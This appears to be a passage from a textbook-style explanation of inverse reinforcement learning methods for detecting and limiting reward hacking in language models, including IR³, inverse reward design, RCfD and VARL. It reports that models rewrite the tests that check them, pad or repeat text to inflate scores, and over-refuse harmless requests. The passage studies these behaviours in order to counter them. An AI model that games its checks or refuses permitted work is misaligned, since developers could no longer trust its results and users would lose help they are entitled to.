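Fanconi and colleagues try to prevent the critic from learning style. Their method scores the reasoning in a worked solution token by token. If every expert solution were a positive example and every policy solution a negative one, the critic could succeed by recognising the expert's style. They therefore include both expert and policy solutions in the positive examples and in the negative examples.

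| | Expert's solutions | Policy's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | The originals | Those with the same final answer as the expert |
| Negative examples | Copies with errors added | Those with a different final answer |

For example, an expert might write "3 boxes of 4 plates make 12 plates". A corrupted copy might read "3 boxes of 4 plates make 7 plates" in the same style, so the critic has to detect the arithmetic error. The remedy requires final answers that a program can compare with the expert's, so it would not work for poems or advice. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are also imperfect, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

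The method was tested with three versions of the reward. The sparse version scores only the last token of a solution, the interval version scores every fifteenth token, and the dense version scores every token. Using the best version for each combination of model and dataset, the method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations. Choosing the best version after seeing the results favours the method, although the sparse version was best in seven of the nine.

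The dense reward was the easiest to over-optimise. On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5 model solved 85.8 percent of problems after training on the sparse reward, 70.1 percent after fine-tuning and 38.4 percent after training on the dense reward. On MMLU-Pro, Fanconi and colleagues found that the learned reward sometimes rose during training without a lasting gain in accuracy, more often when the reward was denser. They attribute this to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which add up to a noisy reward for the policy.

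The same dense reward still contained useful information. Picking the highest-reward solution out of 16 from the model that had dropped to 38.4 percent raised accuracy to 55.7 percent. Across all models, datasets and versions, such selection helped in 26 of 27 cases. Choosing among 16 samples puts far less optimization pressure on a reward than thousands of training updates do, so a reward can be good enough for selecting solutions but not for training.

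A dense reward can also help people find errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in otherwise correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. Depending on the model, the drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 percent of cases, compared with about 12 percent by chance. The critics had trained on expert solutions with planted errors, so natural mistakes might be harder to locate.

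### Inferring what a trained model pursues

IRL can also take a trained model as its demonstrator. Here a developer wants the inferred reward to include any flaw the model has learned to exploit, because the aim is to find it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models trained on human preferences. The method needs only the model's answers from before and after that training, not the reward used in it.

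It starts from the same formula as before, with the earlier model as the reference. If the trained model is the reference reweighted by exp(reward/λ), then an answer's reward is high when training has made that answer more common. To estimate the reward, the researchers train a network to identify which of five answers to a prompt came from the trained model. The other four come from the earlier model. The network scores each answer and chooses between the five by the Boltzmann rule. The unknown Z(q) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels out. Suppose the trained model gives one of the answers eight times as often as the earlier model did, and gives the other four as often as before. The network should then pick the first with probability 8 / (8 + 4), or about 67 percent.

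The researchers next use a sparse autoencoder to break each reward score into a sum of contributions from features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another network's internal activity as a few active features out of a large set. To interpret a feature, the researchers have GPT-4o describe the passages that activate it most.

Finally, the method examines these contributions in a small set of known examples of reward hacking. It flags a feature if its average contribution to those answers is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. The second condition matters because a feature such as helpfulness raises the reward of nearly every answer, hacked or not.

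Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction on models trained with five known reward functions. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards, which is 1 if both put all answers in the same order, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which contradicts these results.) New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the originals, so the judge rated the two almost equally.

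They then looked for hacking in three settings: an artificial one with a known true reward, one where models wrote too much, and one where models refused too often. The flagged features separated hacked from normal answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the original reward and simple rules such as measuring length. In the setting where models wrote too much, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as restating the same point and adding unnecessary caveats.

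Developers can use the flagged features to repair the model. The most successful of four approaches overall is to train it further on the reconstructed reward, subtracting the flagged features' contributions as a penalty. This cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. In the artificial setting, the gap between the reward the model optimized and the true reward shrank from 1.86 to 0.41.

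The reconstruction detects only what training changed. If the earlier model already flattered users just as often, the reconstruction assigns flattery no extra reward and so doesn't reveal it. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same change in behaviour, but they argue that a reward only has to explain the change well enough for developers to find and alter the features responsible.

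The more serious restriction is that the method needs a set of answers already known to be hacked. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, but they say that having to identify these answers first limits the method's use against hacking that nobody has anticipated. A reconstructed reward for the shower robot would show a strong preference for running water, but the method could flag that preference as a fault only after somebody had found the robot in the shower and realised that it shouldn't be there.

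## Using demonstrations alongside a written reward

Designers who turn to IRL usually already have a reward, such as a formula, a set of software tests or a model trained on human ratings. This reward may be right in most situations, so discarding it would waste what the designers know. Several methods therefore keep it and use evidence from people to limit the harm where it is wrong.

### A written reward as evidence

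*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The reward works in every situation she has in mind, but when the robot meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover, it drives straight through.

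Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the written reward as one more thing a person did. Alice chose it because it led to good behaviour on her test maps, so it is evidence about what she wants there, but not about anything the maps lacked. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for the features, w the weights that express what she really wants, and φ̃ the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ on the test maps. Then

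P(w̃ | w) = exp(βw · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. This is the Boltzmann rule with reward functions in place of actions, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards.

Suppose the test map has a dirt route and a grass route, and the dirt route is worth 1 more to the person writing the reward. If β is 2 and she chooses between two rewards, one leading to each route, she writes the one that leads to the dirt route with probability 0.88. The person with the joystick chose the better room with the same probability, so the written reward is as informative as one such choice.

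No route on the test map crosses lava, so the total for lava is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of the numerator and every term of Z(w), so her reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

Computing Z(w) is difficult because it requires a separate plan for each reward she could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a shortcut that turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot computes how it would behave on the test maps under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum entropy IRL on those demonstrations.

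### Planning around the unknown

Suppose crossing the lava could be worth anything from −10 to +1, and going around it is worth −2. A robot that takes the written reward literally counts the lava as 0 and drives across. A robot that plans for the worst case counts it as −10 and takes the detour. It would take any detour worth more than −10.

A robot that used the average of the range, −4.5, would also take this detour, but it would cross the lava if the detour carried a penalty of 5. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which this choice changed the route. The learner knew the reward of every square on a grid except one, for which the prior had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Planning with average rewards, it valued the route across the unknown square at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it went across. When it subtracted two standard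 deviations from its estimates, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and it went round.

Adding a constant to one of the possible rewards can change the choice made by worst-case planning, even though it doesn't change which options that reward favours. Suppose two rewards remain possible, one giving the kitchen 3 and the shower 0, the other giving the kitchen 1 and the shower 2. The kitchen's worst value is 1 and the shower's is 0, so the robot picks the kitchen. If 2 is subtracted from both numbers in the second reward, the kitchen's worst value becomes −1 while the shower's stays at 0, and the robot picks the shower. The rewards therefore need a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and giving the average behaviour on the training map a value of zero worked best. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

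The main experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) used simulated grids. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 5 percent lava. With a separate feature for each type of ground, IRD reliably kept the robot off the lava. In another condition, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but on the test map one sensor read some squares as the target while the other read them as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could be drawn to those squares. The IRD robot had no basis for favouring one sensor, since a reward based on either would have worked in training, and it went to a target on which both agreed.

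The same reasoning could protect the shower robot. If its designers had tested it only in the kitchen, a high reading in the shower would be no evidence that they wanted it there. But this works only if the robot has some feature that distinguishes the two rooms. If its only input is a detector that reports "kitchen" under water, the shower looks familiar and gives it no reason for caution. The hardest of the 2017 conditions had a similar problem. A classifier had to label every square as dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluated it. The classifier could label lava as target, and both the literal robot and the IRD robot did worse as a result.

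Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, where the robot asks the designer to compare reward functions and chooses each question to be as informative as possible. This approach substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which is easier than writing one that works everywhere, and treats them all as evidence about one true reward.

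Two more recent methods keep the written reward but address its errors without demonstrations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025) adds a correction learned from people's preferences between trajectories. A bad reward may need changing at only a few steps, such as the one into the shower, and the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. Like IRD, both methods assume that the written reward gives information about what people want but does not define it.

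### Matching the score of a demonstration

With language models, the existing reward is often a reward model, a network that scores answers. The usual KL penalty limits over-optimisation, but finding the right λ can take many expensive training runs. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the target instead. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), scores both the model's answer a and a demonstration d to the same prompt, and trains the model on

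−(score of a − score of d)²

If the demonstration scores 2, an answer that scores 1 receives −1, one that scores 2 receives 0, and one that scores 3 receives −1. The model therefore gains by moving its score closer to the demonstration's, whether that means raising or lowering it. An answer that exploits a loophole to score far above any demonstration receives a low reward, even if nobody has identified the loophole.

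In the flat, ten minutes of cleaning by the owner might score 6 on the robot's sensor. If the robot spent ten minutes in the shower, it would score 10 and receive a reward of −16. But six minutes in the shower and four in a hall where the sensor reads 0 would also score 6, so the robot would receive the same reward as for cleaning. The method removes the incentive to score higher than the owner, but it can't distinguish between behaviours with the same score.

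Rita and colleagues tested RCfD on three tasks, mostly with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. In the first, the model continued Wikipedia articles, and the reward was the average log-probability per token that the original model assigned to the text. Human text scored −1.95. A model trained to maximise the score reached −0.19 by repeating the same sentences, and a judging model classified only 1 percent of its articles as human. RCfD scored −1.94, and 33 percent of its articles were classified as human, compared with 20 percent for the original model. Adjusting how the original model samples words worked equally well, so this task is better evidence that RCfD avoids the failure than that RCfD is needed to avoid it.

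In the second task, the model continued positive film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive they were.

| Training | Average score | Judged positive | Judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human demonstrations) | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximise the score | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Maximise the score, λ = 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Match the score (RCfD) | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

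A well-chosen KL penalty did slightly better than RCfD on the judge's two measures. RCfD's advantage is that nobody had to search for λ.

The third task was summarising Reddit posts. The demonstrations scored 4.14 on the reward model and averaged 40 tokens. RCfD's summaries closely matched that score, at 4.17, but averaged 138 tokens. As with the robot in the hall and the shower, the model had found a different way to get the same score. When Rita and colleagues made length a second quantity to match, the average fell to 39 tokens and the score was 4.23. This fix depended on someone noticing the length and knowing how to measure it.

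RCfD gives up any improvement over the demonstrations in the measured reward. If the reward counts clean plates and the flatmate washes six, a robot that washes ten receives −16, the same score it received in the shower. T-REX would have continued the trend towards more plates. Answers can still improve in ways the reward doesn't measure. For example, the judge called 99 percent of RCfD's length-matched summaries accurate, compared with 91 percent of the demonstrations. The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it inherits any bias in the scores those demonstrations receive.

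### Passing a test in the way a person would

For code and mathematics, the existing reward is often a verifier. Verifiers make mistakes, and accepting bad answers is especially dangerous because a model can learn to produce more of them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately faulty verifiers while an exact verifier checked every answer. Training on a verifier that was too lenient reduced the model's true reward in every repetition, though not always significantly.

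A KL penalty preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that this includes wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the reference model solves a problem honestly 20 percent of the time and tricks the verifier 1 percent of the time, the best policy still produces one trick for every 20 honest solutions. In theory, the penalty preserves hacking without making it relatively more common, though the results of real training can be much worse.

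Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add demonstrations to the verifier. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), trains a discriminator alongside the policy and uses the reward

(1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration. An answer earns a high reward only if it passes and also looks like something a demonstrator would write. The discriminator trains only on policy answers that pass, because D doesn't affect the reward of the others. As in RARO, half of its policy examples come from a store of older answers.

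The main test of hacking used Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the model returns two files, its solution and the test that checks the solution. The verifier runs whatever test the model returns, so the model can pass by rewriting the test, which it is supposed to leave alone. Damani and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on demonstrations. They then compared VARL with training on the verifier alone, using KL penalties of three strengths, including zero.

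With the verifier alone, the model hacked more than 96 percent of the time at every strength. With VARL, it hacked 1 percent of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, nearly matching a model trained with an honest test. Hacking increased briefly around step 30 before falling. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator classified them as the policy's output.

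The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10 percent of them were hacks. Suppose that 90 percent of the policy's passing answers are hacks. An ideal discriminator gives a hack 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest answer 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so an honest answer scores nine times as much. But if the policy's share of hacks falls to 1 percent, a hack gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 and an honest answer only 0.48. The ideal discriminator would then push hacking back up towards the 10 percent rate in the demonstrations. It is encouraging that VARL stayed near 1 percent, but the formula gives no reason to rely on this. VARL may have stayed there because the stored answers included the hacks from around step 30, which made hacking look more typical of the policy than it still was.

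Multiplying the two rewards also matters, because a hack that the discriminator recognises then earns almost nothing. If they were added, every hack would earn at least 1 for passing, more than an honest attempt that failed. Adding them gave markedly worse results on Countdown-Code, but the choice made little difference in a second task, fixing errors in Python programs.

There, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as training on the verifier alone did, and kept its changes as small as those of human programmers. The model trained on the verifier alone rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the changes small but did not improve accuracy. A demonstration shows much more clearly that a change is small than why it is correct.

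The third task was writing stories, with a language model's preference in place of a verifier. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. Training on the preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of the human ones. When given whole stories, the discriminator relied mostly on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues gave it short descriptions of plot, characters and style instead. They list unstable training and the choice of the discriminator's input among the method's remaining problems, and leave noisy verifiers to future work.

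### When the reward, the demonstrations or both are wrong

The question about limescale shows how differently RCfD and VARL respond to the same mistake. Suppose a correct reward is 1 for vinegar and 0 for bleach, good demonstrators recommend vinegar 90 percent of the time, and the policy currently recommends each half the time. The table gives the average reward for each answer under different errors, assuming VARL's discriminator is ideal.

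| What is wrong | RCfD: vinegar | RCfD: bleach | VARL: vinegar | VARL: bleach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is 1 for both | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| The reward is 1 only for bleach | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 90 percent of demonstrations recommend bleach | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The reward is 1 only for bleach, and 90 percent of demonstrations recommend it | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.47 |

VARL works well with a lenient verifier because its discriminator can still distinguish the two answers, whereas RCfD can't because both answers score the same as the demonstrations. RCfD does better if the reward is backwards. Most demonstrations then score 0, so RCfD trains the model to score 0 too, and the model recommends vinegar. VARL gives no reward for vinegar, however many experts recommend it, because vinegar fails the test. A verifier that rejects good answers is therefore a serious problem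 for VARL. RCfD works best when a loophole scores higher than the demonstrations.

With a correct reward and bad demonstrations, VARL still favours vinegar, though only slightly, while RCfD matches the demonstrations' low score. The correct reward protects VARL from bad demonstrations only in what the verifier checks. If the demonstrators write correct but unreadable programs, the discriminator will reward unreadable ones.

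IRD needs no demonstrations because its human evidence is the reward the designer chose. It protects against a wrong reward only in situations that she did not consider. If she tried the limescale question and kept a reward that leads to bleach, IRD counts this as evidence that she wants bleach, and a higher β makes that evidence stronger. Its model allows for occasional random mistakes by the designer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes to later work. Somebody must also record which situations she tested. If the record wrongly includes the bathroom, the robot will treat a faulty reward there as her considered choice.

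None of the three methods can correct an error that the reward and the human evidence share. An example is the recordings of cleaners standing in the shower because their badges had the same fault as the robot's sensor. RCfD would set the robot's target at the shower's score, and under VARL standing in the shower would pass the test and match what a demonstrator did. A designer who judged her tests by the sensor would keep a reward that sends the robot there, and IRD would rely on her choice. Correcting such an error takes evidence from outside both sources. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a correction based on audits reduced hacking and increased the share of correct answers in simple one-step problems. In the flat, an audit could simply involve someone looking at the kitchen.
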